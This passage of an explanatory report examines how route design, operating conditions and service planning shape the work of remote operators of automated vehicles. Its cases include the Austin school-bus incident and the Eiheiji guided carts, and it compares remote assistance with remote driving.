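# How operating conditions and service design affect the work of remote operators of automated vehicles

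## What a remote operator does and what can make the job hard

A remote operator monitors, advises or drives an automated vehicle from a distance, usually from a desk with video screens in a control centre. Robotaxi companies, trucking firms and shuttle operators employ remote operators because vehicles with nobody at the wheel still meet situations their software cannot resolve. *Remote operation of CAVs*, a study from the British transport research laboratory TRL, lists such situations as system failures, conditions the vehicle cannot handle, and passengers who need support. How often vehicles need this help is hard to find out. United States Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven developers in February 2026 how often people step in to help their vehicles, and all seven declined to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

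### A request for help, step by step

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the American robotaxi company's account of its own procedure, describes a robotaxi approaching a construction site where traffic cones are set out in an unusual pattern. The cones close or shift a lane, but the software cannot establish which one. The vehicle's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, sends an agent a question about which lane the cones close. Before answering, the agent can view live pictures from the exterior cameras next to a three-dimensional drawing of what the car's sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose.

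In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a path, but the ADS keeps control of the vehicle. It continues to process sensor data while it waits, so it may detect that the road has cleared before the agent answers. It may still stop even after the agent has replied. If the vehicle cannot continue, a roadside crew retrieves it manually. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help, but gives no count.

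SAE International's standard J3016 grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and driverless services run at level 4. At that level the automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving and handles its own failures without a driver ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions, known as its operational design domain (ODD). Andersson and Söderman (2024), in *Navigating the Challenges of Remote Operations of Automated Road Vehicles*, divide these conditions into scenery such as road layout, environmental conditions such as weather, and moving elements such as other traffic. They count connectivity as an environmental condition, so an ODD can allow a vehicle to run only when its link to the control centre is good enough.

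When an automated driving system reaches the limit of its capabilities, it has to bring the vehicle to a stable state, usually a stop, called the minimal risk condition. The automatic action that leads to this state is the minimal risk manoeuvre. AVSC (2023), a best-practice document from an industry consortium, uses "trigger" for a circumstance that exceeds the system's capabilities and can prompt a request for human help. The vehicle is not supposed to depend on that help. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told a senator that if no specialist responds to one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

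### Monitoring, assistance and driving

The operator's job takes three forms, depending on how much driving the operator does. In remote monitoring, the operator watches vehicles without driving them. In remote assistance, the operator gives information, permission or a suggested path while the ADS keeps driving, as in the case of the cones. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for slow vehicles on predefined routes, names the same functions and allows remote driving only in "very limited conditions". "Handover" here means any transfer of a decision or control from the ADS to the operator, whether the operator then types "left lane" or takes hold of a steering wheel.

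In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who is responsible. He writes that under remote assistance the computer remains in charge of driving and, by implication, of safety, while a remote driver performs the driving task personally. He also reproduces the industry consortium's longer list of remote work, which includes dispatching vehicles, helping customers and talking to police and firefighters. An operator whose job is described as "assistance" may have several of these duties in one shift.

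Companies differ on whether remote operators may drive a vehicle or only advise it. Aurora's specialists cannot steer a truck, while Tesla told the senator that its operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only Waymo's Event Response Team, which works from the United States and handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's agents do not continuously watch any vehicle or set of vehicles. They respond when the ADS sends a request, so they first see each scene when the question appears on the screen.

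### A wrong answer in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, describes one such request in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road to pick up children. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars drove past the bus.

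The ADS then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody crashed, but the manoeuvre is illegal in Texas. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update while regulators were examining earlier school-bus incidents in the city.

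The software's initial response was correct, but the agent's answer reversed it. This is hard to reconcile with all seven companies' statements to the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. An ADS can reject a suggested path into a wall because its sensors detect the wall. It has much less information for checking an answer about something it could not classify, so the agent's error goes uncorrected. The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" doesn't show which one the agent got wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

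### Limits of the person at the screen

To answer the Austin prompt correctly, an agent needed situation awareness. The usual account, based on Mica Endsley's 1995 work, has three levels: perceiving what matters in a scene, understanding it, and anticipating what happens next. Here the agent had to notice the lights and stop arms, know that they require oncoming traffic to wait, and expect that a child might cross. A driver in the car builds this awareness over the minutes before the bus comes into view, but a remote agent has to build it from scratch through cameras, without feeling the car's motion, while the ADS waits. Rewinding the video shows the agent some of what happened earlier, but it takes time. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that the standard classifications of automated driving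 overlook the particular difficulties of being in charge of a vehicle from outside it.

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to their capacity. Too much workload leads to rushed answers, but too little is also a problem, and a likely one in this job. Andersson and Söderman expect operators to spend most of their time monitoring, some of it assisting and very little driving, and they warn of boredom as well as fatigue. If they are right, operators will get the least practice at driving, the skill they need in the most awkward situations.

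Long quiet periods reduce vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The danger is greatest in remote monitoring, where the operator must notice the problem unaided. An operator who works on request gets an alert but must still go quickly from idleness to a correct judgement. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, in rotations of three or four days on. The company trains them in managing fatigue, requires them to leave the workstation during breaks, and restricts conversation and personal devices in the room. These rules are sensible, but Interiano's letter includes no measurements of attention late in a shift.

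Switching between tasks can also make the job harder. People are slower and make more mistakes just after a switch, since they have to set aside the old problem and recall the rules of the new one. A remote operator can switch between vehicles or between roles, such as from answering a question to driving. Andersson (2021), in *Remote operation of heavy vehicles*, listed both kinds of switching as unsolved design problems. He asked in particular how an operator who swaps between vehicles can stay aware of what each one's ADS can do, and whether people become psychologically detached from a vehicle they are not sitting in. He raised these as research questions and did not offer measured answers.

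Latency, the network delay in the video link, limits what the operator can know. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 35 miles per hour, the limit on the Austin street, a car travels nearly four metres in 250 milliseconds. A remote driver would therefore see the view from nearly four metres back, and any correction would take more time to reach the car. At 10 miles per hour, the distance is a little over one metre. Senator Markey's office cites research by Stefan Neumeier and others which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Motional reported a delay of 300 milliseconds from vehicle to operator and 80 back. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500.

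For remote assistance, the office found no research or federal standard that defines a dangerous level of delay, and it is not clear that a single number could. When a stationary car has sent a question, a quarter of a second of network delay is short compared with the time a person takes to look and decide. The greater risk is that the scene changes during the exchange, so the answer is out of date when it arrives. In the letter, the senator asked how long a vehicle waits before a person begins to deal with its request, which would reveal more about the operator's work than network delay does. Aurora gave no figure, and the delays the office published cover only the network link.

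A misreading of the picture or the question seems the most likely cause of the Austin error, though the preliminary record does not settle it. The office suggested that a slow connection, or an agent without an American driving licence, might explain the error. Neither explanation fits very well, because the bus was standing still and the agent was in Michigan, whereas the agents with only foreign licences work overseas.

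### The position paper of 2020

Human-factors specialists had raised most of these difficulties with regulators before driverless services reached their present size. Two bodies of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) write the international rules. WP.29 covers vehicle construction, and WP.1 covers road traffic and its conventions. In *Human Factors in International Regulations of Automated Driving Systems*, Carsten, a transport researcher at the University of Leeds, describes WP.29 as mainly vehicle engineers and WP.1 as mainly lawyers, with hardly any contact between them and little knowledge of human factors in either. Carsten was presenting the work of Human Factors in International Regulations for Automated Driving Systems (HF-IRADS), a group formed to fill that gap. The group works under the International Ergonomics Association, which has a seat at UNECE as a non-governmental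 organisation.

In September 2020 HF-IRADS submitted a position paper on remote support and control to WP.1 and to GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles under WP.29. The paper distinguishes remote assistance, remote management and remote control. It defines remote assistance as support and breakdown help from a service provider. In remote management, which resembles air traffic control, a controller authorises a vehicle to move or to leave its prescribed path. Remote control ranges from limited guidance around road works to full driving, at low or even high speed.

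These terms do not match the ones used above. SAE and the companies use "remote assistance" for much of what HF-IRADS calls "management". HF-IRADS classes path guidance around road works as control, but at Waymo it is advice that the ADS may reject. The comparison with air traffic control fits some services better than others, since controllers watch their traffic continuously and Waymo's agents do not. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* shows that UN delegations were still debating in 2026 whether "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean different things.

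The paper covers the usual ergonomic topics: training and personnel, controls and displays, communication channels, control room management and passengers' needs. It also covers service design, meaning the operator company's choices about such things as routes, speeds and staffing, and includes the definition of a service's ODD under that heading. This addition is significant because it treats the decision about where a vehicle may run as a decision about working conditions. Engineers and commercial planners would normally make that decision without consulting anyone in the control room.

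The conclusions were that remote control and operation is complex, and that nobody should assume remote handling "constitutes a viable backup" for problems that an ADS encounters. Each application needs its own safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evidence was lacking that people could safely operate vehicles remotely on public roads, and the design of the control room was vital. Carsten also noted that WP.1 defined an ADS as hardware and software, with no mention of a remote centre, so a service might depend on people whom the definition left out.

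The official record of GRVA's September 2020 session wrongly says that the paper presented teleoperation as a viable backup solution, when it had concluded the opposite. The conclusions appear correctly only in the February 2021 record, after an expert from the association had presented the work in person. Both passages are on the document page for IEA's *Human Factors Challenges of Remote Support and Control* (2021). After the presentation, GRVA agreed that its group on functional requirements should consider the matter. ISO's *Road Vehicles*, a draft specification on human remote support, has since taken up part of the programme with a model of human capabilities and limitations for remote monitoring and assistance, but it does not cover remote driving.

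The position paper rests on expert judgement and predates services on the scale of Waymo's, which by February 2026 provided more than 400,000 rides a week with remote assistance. That record is strong evidence that a service with remote support can run on public roads. It is weaker evidence about the operators, because the companies withhold how often requests occur and because it concerns advice far more than remote driving. The paper's requirement of a separate safety case for each application still seems right.

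### What the company decides beforehand

Andersson and Söderman, researchers at the Swedish state-owned research institute RISE, have tried to explain how these choices affect the operator. They describe remote operation as a socio-technical system, meaning that its technical and human parts affect each other so closely that designing them separately causes problems. Their model links seven elements: the vehicle's capability, the control modes (monitoring, assistance and driving), the ODD, the operator's tasks, the interface, the operators themselves and the organisation around them.

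In one path through the model, a company sends vehicles onto streets that their ADS does not handle well. The vehicles need help more often, so the operator switches more often between monitoring, assisting and perhaps driving. Each operator can then look after fewer vehicles, because that number depends on how often these transitions happen and how long each takes. If the company has already set its staffing on the assumption that each operator can handle more vehicles, the operators have to do the extra work. Andersson and Söderman trace this to "left-over" task allocation, in which engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to compensate for automation that is not competent for its ODD, which redesigning the screen will not fix.

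Their account is based on research projects and expert workshops. It gives the direction of the links but does not measure their strength, and they say the model still needs testing in actual system design. So a company cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on better displays or on an easier route.

A sharper picture or more training might have helped the agent who misjudged the cones. The company might also have prevented the mistake by choosing a route that avoided the site, having the vehicle stop before the question reached the agent, or putting enough colleagues on shift to allow a second look at the video. How much of an operator's burden comes from the person and the screen, and how much from the company's earlier decisions about route, handover procedure and staffing?

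## Dedicated tracks and mixed traffic: which situations reach the operator

Where the vehicles run largely determines what can go wrong in front of them. People in the industry often contrast dedicated tracks, which a service has wholly or mostly to itself, with mixed traffic, meaning public roads shared with ordinary cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Most real routes lie somewhere between the two. An airport people mover on a fenced guideway encounters no other traffic. A bus on a bus-only road encounters it only where another road crosses. A walking trail has no cars, but a pedestrian or a dog can step in front of the vehicle anywhere along it. A shuttle on a fixed route through ordinary traffic encounters every kind of road user, but at the same junctions every day, while a robotaxi covering a whole city encounters them at places that change from trip to trip.

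The word "dedicated" therefore means little without details of who must stay off the route and where others may cross it. A short path in Japan shows how much the crossings matter.

### One path, two kinds of service

The town of Eiheiji, in central Japan, runs small electric carts on a path that follows a railway closed in 2002. Eiheiji Town's *自動運転「ZEN drive」の取組について* (2023), a set of slides about the service, describes the path as about 6 kilometres long and about 3 metres wide. No road crosses the southern 2 kilometres, and the carts run there at level 4 with only passengers on board. The northern 4 kilometres have 16 crossings, and carts run there at level 2, which requires constant human supervision, so a staff member rides along.

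A route can be almost empty for most of its length and still need a person's judgement at a few crossings. *無人自動運転等の CASE 対応に向けた実証・支援事業* (2023), a research consortium's report on the project to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), explains that the driver on board stops at each crossing, checks the road and decides when to go. Consultants surveyed the crossings by eye in 2021. Of the 87 cars they recorded, 55 went through a single crossing, at Aratani, at around 40 kilometres per hour. Most of the other crossings had a handful of cars or none, but at some of them drivers went through without slowing. Beside a school, pupils waited for the cart in the crossing instead of at the stop.

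On the southern stretch, each cart steers along a wire under the path and sets its speed using radio tags in the ground. The operational design domain allows speeds of up to 12 kilometres per hour and excludes heavy rain, snow, dense fog, darkness and ice, according to METI's *Operation of Automated Driving Vehicle with a Level 4 System Approved* (2023). Three carts run on the route, with a fourth in reserve. One person in a control room at Aratani, at one end of the route, oversees up to three carts. The town hires part-time staff for this work, including older residents and university students. Level 4 service began on 28 May 2023 and runs at weekends and on public holidays, according to Arab News Japan's *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024).

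Hitachi, a city north-east of Tokyo, has a bus line that runs partly on a reserved road. Like the Eiheiji path, this road was built on the bed of a closed railway. Ordinary traffic crosses it at junctions but otherwise stays off it. The Hitachi bus is full-sized, unlike the Eiheiji vehicles, but its separation from traffic is more like that on the northern part of the Eiheiji path than on the southern part.

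### Five properties of a request

Requests for help from an Eiheiji cart, a bus on a reserved road and a robotaxi in a city centre differ in how often they come, how varied they are, how ambiguous the scene is, how quickly the operator must answer, and how much the right answer depends on what other people do.

At Eiheiji, most contact between the operator and the carts comes from scheduled departures. The service makes three round trips an hour, and before each of the six departures the operator checks that passengers have boarded and tells the cart to start. METI's consortium estimated that this takes less than a minute per cart. With three carts, the work takes at most three minutes of a 12-minute cycle, or a quarter of the operator's time, but the consortium calculated this without timing any operators.

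Unplanned requests are harder to count. *基準緩和認定実例（実用化）*, a record sheet from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), covers the year from April 2021, when the same southern stretch ran at level 3 and a remote operator still had to be ready to take over. It lists no near misses but does not explain how anyone looked for them, and a cart can need help without a near miss. A bus on a reserved road should need help more often, since every crossing adds a chance of problems. It is unknown how much more often robotaxis need help, because the companies withhold the figure.

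The variety of situations is easier to judge, because the cart handles many encounters itself. If someone is walking ahead of it, it slows down, follows or stops, and sets off again when the path clears. Only a few kinds of problem reach the operator: an obstacle that stays where it is, a technical fault, a passenger in difficulty or an injury. The bus operator deals with these too, as well as problems at crossings, such as a car stalled across the bus road or a driver who has turned into it by mistake. In a city centre, the possible situations are too varied to list in full. They include Waymo's unusual traffic cones and the Austin school bus, and an agent who has learned to deal with both may still meet something new, such as a street party.

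Ambiguity increases in a similar order. The Eiheiji operator mostly has to establish whether the path is clear and the passengers are safe. The cart can only follow the wire, so the operator has no lane to choose, which makes the decision easier. The remedy is sometimes slower, though, because the operator cannot suggest a way round a fallen branch. The consortium designed the system so that an operator could briefly drive a stuck cart remotely. If that fails, somebody has to go out to it. At a bus crossing, the operator may need to judge whether an approaching driver has noticed the bus, which is difficult from a pavement and harder through a camera. A city agent often has to work out what an object or a person's gesture means before deciding what to do.

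How long a remote operator has to act depends on what a stopped vehicle blocks. Fukui Prefectural Public Safety Commission's *対象者許可票* (2023), the permit for the Eiheiji service, notes that a cart leaves about 1.5 metres free on its right, moving or stopped, so walkers and cyclists can pass. MLIT's *国内初！ 運転者を必要としない自動運転車（レベル４）の認可について* (2023) reports that the transport ministry approved the cart on the basis that it can stop safely by itself after a breakdown or a sudden change in the weather. An operator there rarely has to act within seconds. But a stopped cart holds up the others, because carts can pass one another at only three places. Partly for this reason, the consortium set departures 20 minutes apart, since somebody can reach the farthest stop and take over a broken cart by hand within about ten minutes. A bus that stops on its reserved road delays the buses behind it, and if it stops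 on a crossing it also blocks ordinary traffic. A robotaxi that stops in a live lane obstructs other traffic immediately.

Other road users complicate the operator's decision least at Eiheiji, where there are few pedestrians and cyclists, according to the permit. At a crossing, an instruction to proceed is safe only if drivers on the other road give way, and the survey of the northern stretch recorded some who did not slow down. In a city centre, drivers behind a stopped robotaxi start to go around it while the agent is still looking at the camera images.

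The robotaxi ranks hardest on every property, and the southern Eiheiji path easiest. This ranking is based mainly on the layout of the routes, without a log of requests to check it against. Layout can be misleading, because people who work on a restricted site know about events that a map would not suggest.

### The exhibition centre's own list

The National Exhibition Centre (NEC) in Birmingham, a private site with its own roads, barriers and marshals, has a level 4 shuttle project under way. Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, asked the people who run the site what could cause problems for such a shuttle. They argued that control-centre records give only a partial picture. Remote operators often work on narrow routes in fixed hours and good conditions, so they seldom see rare events.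 A site's safety staff also prevent many accidents, which therefore do not appear in the data even though the danger remains.

The researchers, most of them at Coventry University, interviewed 13 people from traffic safety, bus driving, event management, and safety and marshalling. Each had three to nine years of relevant experience. They met in groups of seven and six for about an hour each. After a briefing on the shuttle and on problems that automated vehicles had met elsewhere, the participants described awkward situations aloud, wrote them on sticky notes and placed the notes on a map of the route. The first author then turned the material into 105 "functional scenarios", which are plain-language descriptions of who does what and where.

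The team sorted the scenarios by what causes the disturbance. The animals include a stag that jumps the fence onto a road with a 15-mile-per-hour limit. The objects include carpet rolls, delivery boxes and a barrier that the wind drags along the road. The road users include a forklift truck driving against the traffic and foreign drivers entering a roundabout the wrong way.

The remaining class, "local control", did not come from existing catalogues of scenarios. During events, the NEC's control centre often changes the road layout by reversing traffic flows, closing routes, or sending cars through the car parks to make room for a longer queue. It can also suspend all transport when a member of the royal family lands at the nearby airport. The centre has no direct link to the automated vehicles, so the shuttle or its remote operator has to work out the new arrangement from temporary signs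 and marshals' gestures.

Private control of a road can create requests to the remote operator as well as prevent them, because a site owner who can keep the public out can also change the traffic rules in the middle of an afternoon. Some of these requests would be ambiguous and would depend heavily on other people. They also seem easier to prevent than requests caused by a stag. If the NEC's controllers told the remote operator about each change in advance, the operator would not have to guess what a marshal's signals meant.

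Medojevic and colleagues also classify the scenarios by what would be difficult for the automated vehicle: perceiving something, manoeuvring around it, or deciding what to do. Eighteen scenarios involve only one of these difficulties (the paper's text says 14, but the total reaches 105 only with the 18 in its table). Another 59 involve two, usually perception and manoeuvre, and 28 involve all three, so more than four-fifths of the catalogue combines difficulties. Medojevic and colleagues conclude that operators need to switch smoothly between monitoring, assisting and intervening. They recommend scenario-based training and displays that change with the type of disturbance, such as highlighting for objects and animals, and prompts for changes in local control.

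They also point out that a remote operator may be unable to handle a scenario that the ADS cannot handle. If a stag leaps out ten metres ahead, no one in a control room can help in time. Such an event would reach the operator only afterwards, as a collision or an emergency stop.

The study provides only limited evidence about workload. It lists kinds of event without recording how often each happens, so a royal visit counts as much as a box in the road. The briefing on earlier problems may have influenced what people remembered. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether further interviews would have produced new scenarios, and the NEC is an unusual place. No operator handled any of the 105 situations, so the statement that complex scenarios raise workload and reduce situation awareness is a prediction, though a reasonable one that could be tested in a simulator.

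### The work that comes with passengers

Bus drivers have tasks besides driving, which route maps and lists of obstacles don't cover. Hashimoto, Wu and colleagues (2025) used these tasks to study the operator's job in *Investigation and Analysis of Necessary Tasks and Responses for Unmanned Automated Bus*. They had earlier observed bus drivers at work from the moment a passenger boards, and had analysed the tasks with bowtie diagrams, which show the causes of a dangerous event on one side and its consequences on the other. They then went through the tasks with drivers and staff of a bus company in Japan and asked who or what would do each one on a level 4 bus with no crew.

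In normal running, the researchers make the remote operator responsible only for passenger safety, because the ADS controls the bus. Allocating the driver's many small duties was harder, and the researchers grouped these by how certain they were of a solution. The system can make announcements, such as asking whether anyone still needs to get off, and automatic passenger counting already exists. Manufacturers still have to confirm whether sensors can reliably detect that standing passengers are holding a rail, or that a closing door has caught someone. The researchers found no workable solution for passengers who use wheelchairs, push prams or cannot see well, because the plan doesn't provide the person they need to help them on and off.

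When something goes wrong, remote operators and field staff share the work. The system may not detect a window broken by a flying stone, so a passenger has to press the emergency button or tell the remote operator, and staff then travel to the bus. Staff also go out to fix a jammed door or fare machine. If a passenger cannot pay, the remote operator talks to them and arranges for them to pay on the next trip. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator speaks to the passengers to calm them, and staff at the scene later guide them to safety.

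Hashimoto and colleagues do not name the route, and their bus had no level 4 certificate, so their list describes a planned service rather than an existing one. Hardly any item on it depends on traffic. For example, a passenger without the fare is the same problem on a reserved road as on a city street. More passengers make more such requests, so a bus operator could receive more of them on an empty road than the operator of a robotaxi with a single rider.

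The Eiheiji consortium reached similar findings by another method. Insurers and risk consultants visited the route, conducted interviews and reviewed the staff's working day from arrival to departure. They scored each possible failure by multiplying the severity of the harm by its likelihood. The fourteen failures on the priority list include earthquake, flood and fire, passengers who stand up too early or fall while getting off, an operator who is away from the screen when an accident happens, and a replacement vehicle that comes late. The only person on the list who is neither a passenger nor staff is a bystander near a stop.

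The list also includes damage to the path where it would affect the guide wire. This equipment makes the Eiheiji route simple for the ADS, but it also adds faults that a car in a city, which has no guide wire, would not have. As with local control in Birmingham, a restricted route replaces some requests with others.

### The bicycle at Eiheiji

On 29 October 2023, five months after the level 4 service opened, a cart with four passengers hit the pedal of a parked bicycle. The Japan Times (2023) summarised the town's official report on the accident. The cart was travelling at about 4 kilometres per hour. It had a camera and a separate sensor unit to detect obstacles, but only the sensor unit recognised the bicycle. The cart detected the contact and made an emergency stop, and no passengers were injured.

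The risk consultants had foreseen something similar. Their sheet gives a score of 12 to a cart hitting a moving bicycle that its sensors miss, and 9 to a cart hitting an object for the same reason. Neither made the priority list, where the lowest score was 16. One accident doesn't prove the ranking wrong, and the outcome was mild, as one would expect at a third of the permitted speed. But the accident shows that the path's restriction applies to cars and not bicycles, and that a bicycle can be a hazard even when no one is riding it.

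More important for the operator, the cart apparently did not request help before the contact. An ADS sends a request when it detects a problem, and this one did not respond to the bicycle in time. Closing a route to cars reduces the number of problems the vehicle can meet, but it does not help the vehicle detect those that remain. Someone watching the forward camera might have stopped the cart, but level 4 rules in Japan do not require constant remote monitoring. The operator's work therefore began after the contact, with the cart stopped and four passengers aboard.

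The town suspended the service and improved the carts' visual recognition, and the carts returned in March 2024. The service closes from December to February anyway, so it lost about a month of scheduled running because of the accident.

Figures from other Japanese trials also suggest that much of what goes wrong has little to do with automated driving. MLIT's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025) counts the incidents known to the ministry in government-backed trials. Those connected with automated driving rose from one in 2022 to two in 2023 and five in 2024, which the ministry attributes to the larger scale of the trials. The ministry also knew of 14 incidents in 2024 that were unrelated to automated driving, four of them vehicle defects. The trials took place on many kinds of road and the count is not a national total, so it cannot show whether restricted routes have fewer incidents. In one of the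 cases linked to automation, a passenger fell when the vehicle accelerated sharply, which could also happen on a fenced guideway.

### Does a restricted route lighten the work?

The case for restricting vehicles to dedicated tracks is strongest for requests about traffic, because a vehicle that never meets a car cannot need advice about one. MLIT's *永平寺ラストマイル自動運転車（レベル３）の認可* goes further, claiming that the 2021 level 3 system at Eiheiji reduced the operator's burden by freeing one person from constantly watching the surroundings of three carts, but it offers no measurement. Even a measured reduction would not show how much the path itself contributes, because the automation improved while the path stayed the same. The simple route did, however, make that automation possible early.

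However, a quiet route may leave operators out of practice. A part-time operator at Eiheiji works some weekends, has no service to run for three months each winter, and may go a whole season without an emergency. When an emergency does occur, Japanese law requires the operator to call the fire service, send a field worker to the scene and report to the police, all while passengers are asking what has happened. Experiments on people with too little to do provide some evidence of how well operators might cope with this sudden increase in work, but they were not conducted on the Eiheiji path.

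Drills are the usual way to address this, and the consortium ran one on 24 February 2023, before the level 4 service opened. Four staff members worked in pairs, one as remote operator and the other as field worker, while four carts ran on the path. They rehearsed an accident with property damage and another with injuries, following a written procedure and a checklist.

In the property-damage exercise, the operator was speaking to the passengers nine seconds after a cart's sensor reported a fault, and the conversation took more than two minutes. At 3 minutes 11 seconds, the operator told the passengers that help was on its way. The field worker travelled by bicycle and was working at the scene by 8 minutes 10 seconds, and the two finished at 13 minutes 8 seconds. The field worker needed about six and a half minutes to reach an accident at the farthest stop. The observers found no serious omissions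 in what the operator or the field worker checked or reported.

The times are good for a small service, but the operator lost time by questioning the passengers in detail before sending anyone, so the consortium moved the dispatch earlier in the procedure. Afterwards, one operator said that there would have been more panic without the written steps, that the role had too many duties, and that it was hard to manage with nobody to consult. Another was still unfamiliar with the equipment and lost track when passengers in the cart called with questions. There was also doubt that a real passenger would keep to the script.

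These comments support scripts for procedures that are the same each time, such as the order of calls to the fire service and the police, but show that scripts are much less useful for answering a frightened passenger's questions. The consortium proposed sample conversations, more practice with the equipment and first-aid courses. It also proposed written criteria for deciding when to send out a field worker, since a passenger who presses the emergency button by mistake does not need one.

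Predictable locations help the field worker arrive quickly. The path has two stops and three passing places, and the field worker knows the way to all of them. A robotaxi company doesn't have such a short, fixed route, so it cannot promise that someone on a bicycle will arrive within seven minutes. The consortium measured this advantage, but only a few times.

The staff in the February exercise knew it was an exercise, had the procedure in their hands, and struggled with the equipment as beginners do. An unannounced drill in March, after the winter closure, would be a much better test of how skills fade. The consortium recommended repeated training, and the priority list of risks relies on regular drills as a remedy for most of its items. That remedy is plausible, but the February exercise cannot show that it works over time.

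The present evidence suggests that restriction probably makes the traffic part of the job much lighter, but operators still have to handle requests from passengers and equipment. Loss of practice is a serious possibility that nobody has measured at Eiheiji. Where one operator is on duty with no colleague to ask, it would be unwise to assume the job is easy because little is happening on screen.

There is also pressure to relax the restriction. METI's *令和４年度自動走行ビジネス検討会 自動運転移動・物流サービス社会実装 WG* (2022) records that participants in a government working group accepted that Eiheiji's very narrow conditions would not be enough for services elsewhere. A resident told Arab News Japan that he would like the route to reach supermarkets and hospitals. That would require the carts to cross roads, which the level 4 carts could not do as of June 2024.

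To automate the decision to cross, the consortium tested a laser scanner that holds a vehicle back if anything approaching will reach the crossing within five seconds. It reported a successful trial on a research site. For other towns, it suggests cameras and warning lights at busy crossings or, where these are impractical, an operator who drives the vehicle across remotely. An Eiheiji official has asked for a rule that would let the person in charge of the service decide whether a cart may cross. On the northern stretch, that person could have to decide 16 times in each one-way trip.

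## Advising the vehicle or driving it: how the operating conditions set the task

An operator at Eiheiji could get a cart over one of those crossings by giving it permission to go or by driving it across. Both require the operator to look at the road and make a decision, but driving also requires controls, a video link with little delay, and practice. The task depends partly on the operational design domain, because in some conditions the ADS only lacks a piece of information, while in others it can't drive at all.

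Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, think developers mostly overlook operating conditions when they choose a remote system. They think robotaxi companies such as Waymo and Zoox chose remote assistance because it is easier to build. The operator's input replaces one part of the software's perception, and the rest of the ADS runs as before. Remote driving needs better video, a faster link and a full set of controls. Hans and Walter recommend that a company first identify the situations its vehicles will meet, then work out which ones the ADS cannot handle alone, and only then choose a remote system.

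Both authors have links to Vay Technology, a Berlin company that sells remote driving. Hans works there. This paper lists Walter at the University of Stuttgart, but *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) lists him at Vay. These links are a reason to check where the argument favours remote driving, though they don't make it wrong.

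### Six layers and a truck

Hans and Walter's method uses a six-layer description of driving scenes from PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated vehicles. They go through the layers in order, identify where an ADS has trouble, and judge whether advice or remote driving would help more. Their example is a level 4 truck that carries goods between depots, mostly on highways, with a short stretch of ordinary streets at each end. They name Aurora, Kodiak Robotics and Torc Robotics as companies with this kind of service.

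| Layer | Trouble on the truck's route | Help that fits, according to Hans and Walter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road | Missing or misleading lane markings, mainly on ordinary streets | Remote driving for long gaps, advice for a single spot |
| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Signs and traffic lights; staff at weigh and toll stations | Remote driving where a stop would hold up traffic; advice at the stations |
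| 3. Temporary changes | Road works, crash scenes, people holding signs | Remote driving |
| 4. Moving objects | Awkward behaviour by other traffic | Usually neither, for lack of time |
| 5. Environment | Darkness, heavy rain, snow, fog | Remote driving on the spot, advice for choosing another route |
| 6. Digital infrastructure | Weak or patchy mobile network | Advice |

In the first layer, the choice between advising and driving depends on the length of the problem. A remote assistant can help a truck past one worn line, but if the markings are missing for several miles, the truck would need help repeatedly, whereas a remote driver can drive the whole stretch. In the second layer, a toll station suits advice because the truck is standing still anyway and the difficulty is understanding what the staff want.

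Most of the case for remote driving concerns the third layer. At road works, a person with a sign may overrule the permanent signs, and at a crash scene it may be right to ignore lane lines that are still visible. A remote driver can interpret such a scene as any driver would and keep driving. Hans and Walter call assistance "more of a last resort" for two reasons. The first is that an assistant can help only after the truck has stopped, which adds a stationary vehicle to an already confused scene. Their second reason is that advice can at best return the ADS to its normal performance, while a remote driver temporarily gives the truck an ability it lacks.

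The fourth layer, moving traffic, limits both kinds of help. If a car cuts in front of the truck, there is seldom time to hand over to a person, so the ADS must handle most moving traffic by itself to run the service. Hans and Walter make an exception for a lane change that the truck has tried and failed to make. When snow hides the lane markings, a remote operator is better than the ADS at guessing where they run, but the snow may also cover the cameras the operator relies on.

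Hans and Walter's evaluation is a structured argument about one kind of truck service, and it works best as a checklist. They write that it confirms their initial hypotheses, but that claim is too strong, since they ran no trial, used no log of requests and put no operator in front of a screen.

### Is advice a last resort?

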